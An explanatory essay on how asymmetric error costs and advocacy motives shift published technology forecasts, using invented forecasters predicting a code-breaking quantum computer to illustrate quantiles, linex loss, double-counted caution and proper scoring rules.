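# Asymmetric Loss and Advocacy in Public Technology Forecasting

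## Forecasts, errors and what they cost

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technology will arrive, what it will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Researchers, companies, analyst firms, government agencies and commentators publish such estimates, sometimes as dates ("by 2030") and sometimes as probabilities ("a 10% chance by 2030"). Other people use them to decide what to build, buy, regulate or guard against.

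Because audiences act on forecasts, a forecaster can have reasons to publish something other than what she believes. She may think that an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other, which statisticians call asymmetric loss. She may also have an advocacy incentive, meaning that she wants her audience to respond in some way, such as by preparing, investing or passing a law. Either motive can lead her to publish an earlier or later date than she believes, and readers cannot detect this from the date alone.

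Most of the theory comes from meteorology and economics, where people repeatedly issue the same kind of forecast and can check the results. Technology forecasters rarely get that chance, because a given machine arrives only once, often long after the public has forgotten who promised it or warned of it.

### Belief, statement and recommendation

Ruth, an invented forecaster, studies computers that could break the encryption banks rely on. She believes the first such machine will probably arrive in about eight years, but in interviews she says "under five". She gives the shorter figure deliberately, because she thinks a bank that prepares three years too soon wastes some money, while one that prepares three years too late loses its customers' accounts.

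Ruth believes it will take eight years, but she says "under five". Her recommendation, which she may or may not voice, is that banks should start replacing their encryption now. An audience that hears only her statement tends to take it for her belief, and may also take it for her recommendation. But she could have said "about eight years, and start now" without contradicting herself.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, drew a related distinction between three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, quality is the match between the forecast and what happens, and value is the benefit decision makers get from using it. Ruth's "under five" is poor on consistency. It might still have value if it prompts banks to act in time, and with some luck it might also come true.

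### One belief, several honest numbers

Ruth's "eight years" summarizes a predictive distribution, the full set of probabilities she gives to the possible arrival dates. Suppose this distribution has a long tail on the late side, since the machine cannot arrive before today but might take thirty years. (The figures below use a lognormal distribution with a median of eight years and a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale.) A point forecast is a single number or date that stands in for the whole distribution, and forecasters commonly use one of four.

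| Summary | Definition | Ruth's value |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | the most likely value, where the curve peaks | 4.9 years |
| Median | the 50% point, with arrival as likely before it as after | 8.0 years |
| Mean | the probability-weighted average | 10.2 years |
| Quantile | the value below which a stated share of the probability lies | 5.0 years, for the 25% quantile |

So if an interviewer asks for the single most likely arrival time, Ruth can truthfully answer "just under five years" while giving three-to-one odds that it will take longer. Her answer isn't shaded, because shading means stating a forecast that differs from one's belief in a chosen direction.

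Which summary is best depends on the loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each possible forecast error. The economist Tae-Hwy Lee (2007), in *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting*, gives the usual requirements: a perfect forecast has zero penalty, no penalty is negative, and the penalty never falls as the error grows in either direction. These requirements don't include symmetry, so an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size can have different penalties.

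*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which summary gives the lowest expected loss under which loss function. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the forecaster should state the mean. If it grows in proportion to the error, at the same rate for overestimates and underestimates, she should state the median. If those rates differ, she should state a quantile, and the two rates determine which one. For a continuous quantity such as an arrival time, no loss function makes the mode the best report in every case. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) proves that one also cannot get around this by asking for a few other summaries, scoring those, and computing the mode from them.

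This would matter less if people who ask for forecasts said which summary they wanted. Mostly they ask for a "best prediction" and leave "best" undefined. Gneiting simulated three forecasters, each predicting a volatile asset's value on 100,000 successive days. One knew the process behind the values and stated the true mean every day. An "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The informed forecaster easily had the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than she did (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had a lower relative error, measured as a share of the forecast (0.87 against 0.97). She lost on absolute error despite her better knowledge because she stated the mean, whereas expected absolute error is lowest for the median, which for these values is less than half the mean.

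### When one error costs more than the other

Under asymmetric loss, an error in one direction is worse than an error of the same size in the other. Lee borrows everyday examples from the economist Clive Granger. Reaching the airport ten minutes late is worse than reaching it ten minutes early, and a lecture room with ten seats too few is worse than one with ten too many. When the forecast is a date, it is too early if the event happens after that date and too late if the event happens before it. Ruth minds a forecast that is too late far more than one that is too early.

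Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969, argued that costs in economics and management will often be lopsided in this way, and suggested adding a constant to the forecast to allow for it. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, showed that the best forecast in such cases is deliberately biased, meaning that its errors do not average out to zero, and that the amount of bias depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. On this theory, a forecaster whose dates keep coming out too early may be forecasting optimally for the losses she faces.

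But Ruth does not have to move her date to take the costs seriously. She can leave the forecast alone and let the costs enter at the decision. Meteorologists have had a rule for this since 1950, with forerunners in the 1920s, as Daniel Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, recounts. Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L, and the bad event has probability p. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who does not protect pays L if the event comes and nothing otherwise, which is pL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than pL, that is, when

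p > C/L.

A hypothetical bank can replace its encryption this year for $20 million, which will save it $200 million if the code-breaking machine arrives within five years, so C/L is 10%. Ruth puts the probability of arrival within five years at 25%, so going without protection would cost the bank an average of $50 million, against $20 million for the replacement. The bank should therefore replace its encryption now. Ruth's forecast is unchanged. Her median is still eight years, and she still thinks there is a 75% chance that the bank won't need the new encryption within five years.

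The 10% threshold is the asymmetry of the costs in another form. If the bank protects and the machine stays away, it has wasted $20 million. If it does nothing and the machine comes, it is $180 million worse off than it would have been with protection. The second mistake costs nine times as much as the first, so the bank should act at anything better than one chance in ten. (The rule treats the choice as now or never. A bank that can wait a year and look again has a harder problem, which analysts solve by working backward from the last decision to the first.)

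Neha Narula (2026), in *bitcoin and quantum computing*, notes that Google plans to move by 2029 to cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, and that a coauthor of a recent Google paper would not bet against a 10% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2030. The 2029 date is a deadline for the move, not a forecast of when the machine will arrive, and a 10% chance may be enough to justify the plan. Narula measures the threat to Bitcoin by multiplying two probabilities: that the machine exists by a given date, and that Bitcoin has not upgraded by then. The second probability does not depend on how fast physicists work, and it can determine whether a modest first probability is alarming or harmless.

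### The price of warning early

People who act on low probabilities will usually find that they acted for nothing. Roulston and Smith illustrate this in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* by putting prices on Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 are out $60, and three sheep at $200 each are worth $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his cries could then be false alarms (forecast events that did not happen), and he would still be right to raise them, because a miss (an event that was not forecast) costs the village ten times as much.

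People stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. Roulston and Smith built a simple model of this effect. It assumes that every forecast probability is equally common and that the share of people who respond to a warning equals the threshold for issuing it, so if warnings are issued only at a probability of 70% or above, 70% of people respond. When protection costs very little relative to the loss it prevents, the best threshold in this model is about 58%, while the plain cost-loss rule would put it near zero. The response curve is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith say that nobody understands the real one well. Still, this loss of response is a serious problem for anyone who defends early warnings by pointing to C/L alone, because that calculation holds only while people respond.

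A forecaster who adjusts her statement for the costs of error also picks one threshold for everybody. Suppose a small retailer would have to spend $80,000 to prevent a loss of $200,000. Its C/L is 40%, so at Ruth's true probability of 25% it should do nothing for now. If it hears "under five" and takes that to mean "more likely than not", it will spend $80,000 to avoid an average loss of $50,000. A cautious bank may instead take "under five" for Ruth's median and subtract a further margin for its own lopsided costs, counting the same caution twice.

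Wilks examines the same problem for forecasters who issue only yes-or-no warnings. In his made-up set of forecasts, bad weather comes on 30% of days, and the forecaster gives a warning whenever she thinks it at least 50% likely. For a user who can spend $10 to prevent a $100 loss, following the warnings costs an average of $11.80 a day, compared with $10 for protecting every day and $7.10 for acting on the forecaster's actual probabilities. This user would do better to ignore the warnings and protect every day, even though the forecaster is skilled, because by setting the threshold at 50% she has in effect decided for the user when to take precautions. This is much of the argument for publishing probabilities, and for institutions that leave the advice to a separate body.

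### Four reasons for a displaced forecast

The public has heard "just under five years" but does not know Ruth's reasoning. Why might a forecaster state a date so far from their central estimate?

She may have reported a different summary of her distribution. Her mode is 4.9 years, and if she gave that, nothing is wrong. The reader should ask for the median or, better, the whole distribution.

Or she may have adjusted the number for how bad each kind of error would be. Her 25% quantile is also just under five years, and that is the right date for her to plan around if being a year too late is three times as bad as being a year too early. On this reading, "under five" is a planning date that suits people who weigh the two errors as she does. Others need to work out the belief behind it before they use it.

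She may instead want to influence or impress her audience. Her forecast then depends on how much she expects listeners to discount it and which date will attract news coverage. This motive has no fixed connection with caution. A founder raising money to build the machine has as much reason to say "under five" as a campaigner who dreads it. In principle, the date a forecaster uses in private distinguishes this case from the previous one. A forecaster who says five years because one kind of error would be worse for her than the other also plans her own affairs around five, while one who says it for effect plans around eight, or around whatever date reflects how bad each kind of error would be for her.

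Finally, the forecaster may be mistaken. A colleague of Ruth's who has misjudged the evidence might sincerely put his median at five years. He needs better evidence, but he has not shaded his forecast, so a reader who adjusts it for caution or salesmanship will misstate his view. People also make a smaller error when they give an offhand date that does not fit the probabilities they would give if asked.

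The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of economists in the United States, collects both point forecasts and probabilities from the same people, so the two can be compared. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, found that most point forecasts for growth and inflation were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. The rest tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode. This difference is hard to explain as a choice among those three measures, but it could still reflect asymmetric loss, a wish to please or inconsistency.

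The explanations are even harder to separate when only the point forecasts survive. Economists had long taken persistent bias in forecasts as a sign of irrationality or strategic behaviour. Timmermann, Elliott and Komunjer (2004), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, proposed asymmetric loss as a simpler explanation and showed that the standard tests of rationality are unreliable if the forecaster's loss is even slightly asymmetric. In a revised version with the same title, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) calculated how much inefficient use of information produces the same test result as a given amount of asymmetry in the loss.

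## How unequal error costs move a stated date, and how to undo the shift

Omar, another invented forecaster, studies the same code-breaking computer as Ruth. Like her, he thinks it is as likely to arrive within the next eight years as later, but he is a little less sure of the timing. He models the logarithm of the waiting time as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with her 0.7. He therefore sees about a two-thirds chance that the machine arrives between 3.6 and 18 years from now.

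Omar thinks a forecast date that is a year too late is three times as bad as one that is a year too early, so his error ratio (late to early) is 3. He has decided to adjust the date he publishes to reflect this, and he can use the theory of asymmetric loss to work out how far to move it. A reader can use the same theory to undo the shift, but only with information that forecasters seldom publish.

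### Costs that rise in a straight line

Suppose every extra year of error costs as much as the one before. Write a for the cost of a year too late and b for the cost of a year too early. If Omar states x years and the machine arrives after t years, his loss is

a(x − t) if t is less than x, and b(t − x) otherwise.

To find the best x, imagine Omar making his stated date gradually earlier. This helps if the machine comes before the stated date, because his forecast is then less late. It hurts if the machine comes afterwards. Let F(x) be the probability he gives to arrival within x years. For each year he moves the date, he expects to save aF(x) and to lose b(1 − F(x)). He should keep going while the saving is larger and stop where the two are equal:

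aF(x) = b(1 − F(x)), which gives F(x) = b/(a + b).

The best date for Omar to state is therefore a quantile of his own distribution. With a = 3 and b = 1, it is the 25% quantile, or lower quartile. At eight years, moving the date earlier removes 1.5 of expected loss per year and adds 0.5, so he moves it. He stops at 4.7 years, where the reduction and the increase are both 0.75.

Rearranging the same equation gives a/b = (1 − F(x))/F(x), where the right-hand side is the odds against arrival by the stated date. Omar's error ratio is three to one, which matches the odds his own probabilities give against the machine arriving within 4.7 years. If a forecaster publishes a date along with a full set of probabilities, readers can therefore calculate the error ratio for which that date would be best, even if she had no ratio in mind.

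| Error ratio | Best quantile | Omar's best date |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 13.7 years |
| 1 | 50% (the median) | 8.0 years |
| 2 | 33% | 5.7 years |
| 3 | 25% | 4.7 years |
| 5 | 17% | 3.7 years |
| 9 | 10% | 2.9 years |

The first row would suit an investor who has to keep a laboratory funded until the machine works. If her date is too early, the money runs out before there is anything to sell, so she does best with a date later than the median. The last row matches the bank with the 10% threshold.

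Granger had already pointed out in his 1969 paper that the adjustment is easy to calculate when costs are linear but unequal. Christoffersen and Diebold derive it and note that it works for a distribution of any shape. The adjusted forecast is the date at which the cumulative curve reaches the required height. (Their formula swaps the letters, so a is the cost when the event comes after the forecast.) Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, credit the result to a 1961 book by Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa, and illustrate it with someone estimating how long a project will take. She would normally say ten days, but she says twelve if finishing late is the more costly surprise and eight if finishing early is.

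Omar cuts his expected loss by about a fifth when he shades his forecast from his median of eight years to 4.7 years. The expected loss falls from 9.7 to 7.9, where one unit is the loss from stating a date one year too early. That is a real gain for someone who must commit to a single date, but the calculation uses Omar's own losses and doesn't apply to a reader whose losses differ.

### A sincere answer that looks shaded

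Omar's mode is 4.2 years and his mean is 11. Like Ruth, he could truthfully give the mode as his most likely date. A listener who heard "in four or five years" could not tell whether he was reporting his mode or had shifted his forecast because of three-to-one error costs.

The resemblance between the mode and the shaded date is partly an accident of the numbers. In a lognormal distribution, the position of the mode depends only on the spread. With Omar's log standard deviation of 0.8 it falls at the 21% quantile, which is the best date for an error ratio of 3.7. If the log standard deviation were 0.4, the mode would match a ratio of 1.9, and if it were 1.2, a ratio of 7.7. So the less certain a forecaster is, the more alarmed her sincere "most likely date" will seem to anyone who takes it for a median. (The scenario *AI 2027* met this confusion, since its title year was close to its writers'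 most likely date and earlier than most of their medians.)

Asking which would serve Omar better doesn't tell the two apart either. The expected costs of stating 4.2 years and 4.7 years are within 1% of each other, because expected cost changes very slowly near the best date.

### Costs that accelerate

Straight-line costs imply that the tenth year of lateness does no more harm than the first. This seems wrong for many technologies. A bank that replaces its encryption a few months late may escape unharmed, but one that does so ten years late may lose all its customers.

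Economists often represent this with linex loss, which is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other. The economist Hal Varian introduced it in the 1970s in work on assessing the value of property. Let e be the stated date minus the arrival date, so that e is positive when the forecast is too late. Apart from a constant that sets the units, the loss is

exp(ce) − ce − 1,

where c controls how lopsided the costs are. A positive c makes lateness the worse error and a negative c makes earliness worse. With c = 0.25 the costs are as follows.

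| Size of error | Cost if too late | Cost if too early | Late cost divided by early cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.034 | 0.029 | 1.2 |
| 4 years | 0.72 | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| 8 years | 4.4 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 12 years | 16.1 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

A forecaster with this loss function has no single error ratio, because she barely cares about the direction of an error when it is small but cares a great deal when it is large.

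The best date again comes from setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero. The condition is that exp(c(x − t)), averaged over all the possible arrival times t, equals 1. Solving for x gives

x = −(1/c) log E[exp(−ct)],

where E means the probability-weighted average. If the arrival time is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, that average is exp(−cm + c²v/2), and the formula reduces to

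x = m − cv/2.

The forecast moves away from the mean by |c| times half the variance, earlier if forecasting too late is the worse error and later if forecasting too early is. With c = 0.25 and a standard deviation of four years, the variance is 16 and the date moves by two years. With a standard deviation of eight years, the variance is 64 and the date moves by eight years, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the shift.

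Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, argued eighteen years before Timmermann and colleagues that a biased forecaster may be rational. He reported that, for a standard regression problem, the shifted forecast has a lower expected linex loss than the ordinary unbiased one, whatever the true values of the unknown quantities. A forecaster with linex loss who insisted on being unbiased would therefore be mistaken. But Zellner thought that past errors alone could not show whether a biased forecaster was irrational, unlucky in the period studied, or sensibly allowing for asymmetric loss.

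### Why the margin should follow the uncertainty

Granger described his constant adjustment as useful but not the best possible. The right adjustment changes with the uncertainty, so a fixed one can be worse than none, as Christoffersen and Diebold found. Suppose a forecaster correctly calculates that she should subtract two years when c = 0.25 and the standard deviation is four years, then keeps subtracting two years even when the standard deviation changes. If the arrival time is normally distributed, her expected linex losses are as follows:

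| Standard deviation | Best shift | Loss with no shift | Loss with a two-year shift | Loss with the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 years | 0.133 | 0.187 | 0.125 |
| 4 years | 2 years | 0.649 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 8 years | 8 years | 6.389 | 3.982 | 2.000 |

A habitual two-year shift is far too small when she knows little, and when she knows a lot it makes her forecast worse than no shift at all. This matters especially for technology dates, because the spread of possible dates for a machine that nobody can build yet may be decades, and it narrows quickly once the first prototypes work. A forecaster whose error costs have not changed should then shift her date much less. Her stated date may even move later on good news, if the news narrows the spread enough.

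With straight-line costs, the shift grows only in proportion to the standard deviation. For a normal distribution and an error-cost ratio of 3, it is 0.67 standard deviations, or 2.7 years when the standard deviation is four years and 5.4 when it is eight. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, explains why. If multiplying every error by some number always multiplies the cost by a fixed factor, as it does with straight-line costs, and the distribution keeps its shape as it widens, the best forecast is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. Linex loss doesn't scale this way, so its shift grows faster than the standard deviation.

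The rule of half the variance does not work for waiting times like Omar's, though. His distribution has a long tail of late arrivals and a variance of about 109. With c = 0.25, the rule would move his forecast 13.6 years earlier than his mean of 11, to a date about two and a half years in the past. The full formula, applied to his actual distribution, gives a best date of 6.5 years. The rule fails because it assumes a normal distribution, which is symmetric and allows the machine to arrive in the past. Most of Omar's variance comes from very late arrivals, which give him little reason to state an early date.

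### Working back from the stated date

Suppose now that Omar announces his weights along with his date, as few forecasters do: "4.7 years, and I count a year too late as three times as bad as a year too early." A reader who wants his central estimate can decode the forecast, that is, work back from the statement to the belief behind it.

She knows that 4.7 years is his lower quartile. In a normal distribution the lower quartile lies 0.674 standard deviations below the centre, so if Omar's waiting time is lognormal with log standard deviation s,

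median = 4.7 × exp(0.674s).

The reader still needs s, which Omar has not given. If he is fairly sure of himself and s is 0.4, his median is about 6 years. If s is 0.8, it is 8 years, and if s is 1.2, it is about 10.5. So even with an honest, precise and correctly applied error ratio, she can only narrow his median to between about 6 and 10.5 years, because she has one equation and two unknowns, the median and s.

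Linex forecasts depend even more on the spread. If a forecaster with a normal distribution announces c = 0.25 and the year 2035, the mean of that distribution is 2037 if the standard deviation is four years and 2043 if it is eight.

If Omar adds that there is a 75% chance of arrival within 13.7 years, the reader has both quartiles. If the distribution is lognormal, its median is the square root of their product, √(4.7 × 13.7), or 8.0 years. Its log standard deviation is the logarithm of their ratio, divided by 1.35, or 0.8. Without the lognormal assumption, the reader knows only that the median lies between 4.7 and 13.7 years, so a forecaster who is willing to publish two numbers should usually make one of them the median.

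Eyting and Schmidt turned this into a method of questioning people, in which they ask for several point predictions of the same quantity and pay for each under a different penalty rule. If the penalty for overestimating is three times the penalty for underestimating, the best answer is the lower quartile. If the ratio is reversed, it is the upper quartile, and if the penalties are equal, it is the median. Participants never have to state a probability. In a laboratory, Eyting and Schmidt compared this method with the usual one, which asks for the probability of each of several preset intervals. The interval method produced distributions that were too narrow. The point predictions avoided this problem and took less time, but they were off-centre in some tasks. People who knew little about the quantity also did better with the intervals, perhaps because the preset boundaries gave them a hint.

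These people knew the penalties in advance because the experimenters had set them. Someone reading a newspaper forecast normally doesn't know the penalties and can't work them out from a single forecast. Given a long run of forecasts and outcomes, statisticians can estimate which summary a forecaster has been reporting. But Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015) argue in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* that even that estimate doesn't identify the loss function, because many different loss functions lead to the same forecast.

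Gneiting identifies all the loss functions for which a given quantile is the best forecast, including some that measure errors on a stretched or compressed scale. Omar might measure errors in multiples, for example, so that arrival in half the stated time is as large an error as arrival in twice that time. As long as he weights errors in one direction three times as heavily as errors in the other, his best forecast is still 4.7 years, and the reader can decode it without knowing which scale he used.

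### Counting the same caution twice

Most readers do not undo the shift. For example, the head of security at a bank hears "4.7 years", takes it for Omar's median, and applies her own error ratio of 3 by planning for the lower quartile. Assuming a log standard deviation of 0.8, she multiplies 4.7 by 0.58 and plans for 2.7 years.

By Omar's probabilities, there is only a 9% chance that the machine arrives within 2.7 years. That deadline would be right for an error ratio of about 10, which neither of them holds. Each made a reasonable allowance, but the bank is now replacing its encryption on a schedule that nobody would have chosen.

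In this example, counting the caution twice is still better than not counting it at all. Under the bank's three-to-one costs and Omar's probabilities, planning for 2.7 years has an expected cost of 8.6, compared with 7.9 for the correct 4.7 years and 9.7 for ignoring the asymmetry and planning for eight. A third adjustment removes most of that advantage. If the head of security passes on "2.7 years" and a cautious finance director applies the same adjustment again, the plan shrinks to 1.6 years, as if the ratio were about 45 to one, and the expected cost rises to 9.5.

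The investor, by contrast, is hurt more if the machine comes late than if it comes early, so she needs the upper quartile, 13.7 years. She hears 4.7, mistakes it for a median and moves it later by the usual factor, which gives her eight years. Her adjustment has only cancelled Omar's, and she runs out of money if the machine takes longer than his central estimate.

Readers can make the same error with official deadlines. *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that many people until recently expected code-breaking quantum computers by 2035. It now describes breaking the widely used RSA encryption scheme as feasible within five years. Google's deadline for new cryptography, which APNIC gives as before 2029, ought to fall ahead of the expected danger and may already include a safety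 margin. If a bank in mid-2026 mistook the start of 2029 for the median arrival date and then made the head of security's adjustment, it would aim to finish around the end of 2027.

Forecasters can also count caution twice on their own. Suppose Omar gets his eight years by dividing the remaining engineering distance by the rate of progress, and is equally unsure about both. If he chooses a cautious quartile for each, meaning a short distance and a fast rate, he gets 3.7 years. That is the best date for an error ratio of about five to one, although he applied three to one at each step. If he then shades the result earlier, he overshoots further.

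*The Perils of Prudence*, by Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, describes this kind of compounding in American regulation of cancer risks. In its example, a risk estimate multiplies five independent factors. If assessors set each factor at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency multiplied cautious assumptions together in the same way. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, that people spent their whole lives outdoors at the most polluted spot, and that humans were as susceptible as the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal. Any one of these assumptions might pass as prudent. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts tried two plausible values for each of only three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

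The agency's senior officials usually saw only a "plausible upper bound", without a best estimate or a range. Like Omar's reader before he adds a second quantile, they knew that the number was biased towards caution but not by how much. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the worst consequence was that this distorted priorities. If every estimate were exaggerated by the same factor, officials could still rank the risks correctly. But the exaggeration varied, so an agency might regulate a small risk tightly and leave a larger one alone.

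Shaded technology dates can change a ranking in the same way. Suppose Omar also forecasts a second machine, with a median of seven years and a log standard deviation of 0.4. At an error ratio of 3, he should state 5.3 years for it and 4.7 years for the code-breaking computer. Someone with the same unequal error costs is right to prepare for the code-breaker first. But a reader with equal costs who takes the two dates at face value will conclude that the code-breaker is likely to come first, even though Omar's median for it is later than his median for the second machine.

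### What "three to one" leaves out

The calculations so far assume that the cost of an error grows in proportion to its size, which Omar may not have meant. His announcement that "A year too late is three times as bad" does not specify how the cost grows. If it grows in proportion, he should say 4.7 years. If his loss is instead the square of the error, multiplied by three when the forecast is too late, the best forecast is an expectile, which is related to the mean as a quantile is related to the median. For Omar, that expectile is 7.8 years.

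That is almost exactly his median. Under squared loss with equal weights he would have stated his mean of 11 years, so the unequal weights moved his date more than three years earlier. But a reader who hears "7.8 years, at three to one" and assumes straight-line costs will take it for a lower quartile and conclude that his median is more than 13 years. To prevent this, Omar would have to say which quantile he is reporting, and "there is a one in four chance by this date" is shorter and clearer than an account of his loss function.

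One ratio may not fit even a single technology. a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* argues that people often exaggerate how soon code-breaking quantum computers will arrive, and that those who call for an urgent, wholesale change overlook the costs and risks of moving too soon. It makes an exception for encrypting data that must stay secret for a long time. Attackers can already copy such data and wait for a machine that can read it, so protection is urgent even if the machine is decades away. The firm invests in blockchain companies and so has a financial interest in how blockchains fare, but the distinction is sound. The harm to long-lived secrets depends on how long they must stay secret as well as on when the machine arrives, and a penalty on the error in a forecast date captures this poorly. An organisation might reasonably use a high ratio for its archives and a low one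 for systems it can replace later, in which case no single shaded date could serve for both.

Decoding also assumes that the forecaster applies his weights mechanically. A person who says "three to one" may have picked a date that felt suitably cautious and then found a ratio to justify it. He may also shade his dates more on some occasions than on others. Schmidt and colleagues' statistical model allows for this by letting the reported quantile vary with circumstances, but estimating the variation requires a long series of forecasts, and Omar has made only one. If he knows that readers will undo his shift, he has a reason to shift further. Experimenters have studied this response with real audiences.

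Finally, forecasters may declare false weights. Eyting and Schmidt's method relies on the assumption that respondents have no stake in the outcome beyond payment for their answers, but a campaigner or company founder does. Suppose Omar, whose median is eight years, wants banks to act at once. He states 2.9 years, his 10% quantile, while still announcing a ratio of 3. A reader who knows his log standard deviation will decode this to a median of about five years and believe she has removed his bias. A founder with the same median could mislead her more simply by stating 4.7 years and declaring no asymmetry, so that she makes no correction. A reader with only one date and one ratio cannot check whether the declaration is honest, because the arithmetic is the same either way.

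## What scoring rules can and cannot make a forecaster report

Someone who pays for a forecast doesn't have to trust the forecaster to be honest, because she can make the payment depend on how the forecast turns out. Suppose a bank hires Ruth to state the probability that the code-breaking computer arrives within five years. After five years, the bank will fine her using a formula it announced at the start. Ruth believes the probability is 25%, but whether she reports that number depends on the formula.

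A forecaster has a reason to exaggerate if her fine is proportional to the gap between her stated probability and the outcome (1 for arrival, 0 for non-arrival), though this formula looks fair. If Ruth thinks the machine has a 25% chance of arriving and states q, her expected fine is proportional to 0.25(1 − q) + 0.75q, or 0.25 + 0.5q. This is smallest when q is zero, so she should say the machine has no chance of arriving. Someone who thought arrival 51% likely would minimize her expected fine by saying it was certain.

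### Why squaring the gap works

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the gap. If a forecaster believes p and states q, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

(Both sides multiply out to q² − 2pq + p.) The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on what she says. The term (q − p)² is zero if she states her belief and positive otherwise, so honesty gives her the lowest expected fine. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's belief, and strictly proper when every other report has a worse one. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) gives the same argument for quantities of any kind. A probability is the mean of an outcome that counts as 1 or 0, so the result here follows from the fact that the mean minimizes expected squared error.

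The formula also gives the price of a misstatement. If Ruth says 50%, her expected score rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Her expected score is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is zero when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which again means q = p.

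The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on events that a forecaster has almost ruled out. If the machine arrives after one forecaster said 1% and another said 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A third forecaster who said 0% has an infinite logarithmic score. According to *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025), supporters of the logarithmic score think this makes people consider every possibility carefully. Opponents reply that forecasters invent tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite penalty.

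### Multiplying the penalty for misses

For the bank, a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, so it may want Ruth's fine to reflect that. The simplest way is to multiply the fine by nine if the machine arrives. With a general multiplier w, her expected fine becomes

wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Setting the derivative to zero gives wp(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, and so

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

The score is no longer proper. A forecaster who believes 10% does best to say 50%, and Ruth, who believes 25%, should say 75%.

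| Belief | Best report if w = 3 | Best report if w = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

The forecaster's stated odds are the odds she believes multiplied by w, since q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p). A reader who knows w can therefore recover her belief by dividing the stated odds by w. If w is 9, stated odds of three to one become one to three, which is Ruth's 25%. This is simpler than decoding a date, because the reader doesn't need to know how wide the forecaster's distribution is. But the reader does need to know w, because a stated 50% means 10% if w is 9, 25% if w is 3, and 50% if w is 1.

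If the bank applies its 10% threshold to the stated figure without decoding it first, it counts its caution twice. Under the ninefold fine, a forecaster who believes the probability is about 1.2% reports 10%, so the bank would spend $20 million to avoid an average loss of about $2.4 million.

Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help, because the same multiplier leads to the same best report. Brehmer proves more generally that a weight that depends on the outcome changes the best report from the ordinary mean to a weighted mean. Gneiting has a similar theorem and remarks that the best reports adapt to weights "in peculiar ways".

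A sponsor can also introduce such weights by accident. Many companies judge forecasts by absolute percentage error, the size of the error divided by the outcome. In three business surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. Dividing by the outcome gives extra weight to small outcomes, which for a waiting time means early arrivals. If Ruth expects her audience to judge her forecast this way, her best forecast is 4.9 years, although her median is eight. If the audience divides the error by the forecast instead, her best forecast is 13.1 years. So a forecaster could say "under five years" only because it minimises her employer's error measure, with no fear of being late and no wish to persuade anyone.

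In an extreme case from Gneiting's simulation of asset values, the informed forecaster had an average absolute percentage error of about 258,000 when she stated the true mean. The error fell to 1.00 when she instead stated the number that minimised it, which was just above zero.

### Asking for a quantile by name

If the bank wants a cautious date from Ruth, it can ask for the date by which she thinks there is a 10% chance that the machine will have arrived. Her honest answer is 3.3 years. The bank can then penalize her using pinball loss, which adds 0.9 for each year that the stated date is too late and 0.1 for each year that it is too early. Her penalty is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 if the machine arrives after two years, and 0.1 × 6.7 = 0.67 if it arrives after ten.

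These penalties have the same linear form as the losses behind Omar's shaded date, but with an error ratio of 9 instead of 3. This time, though, the bank has named the quantile in its question and chosen the penalties to match, so everyone knows what the number means. Gneiting advises anyone who collects point forecasts either to announce the scoring formula beforehand or to name the summary they want and use a score that suits it.

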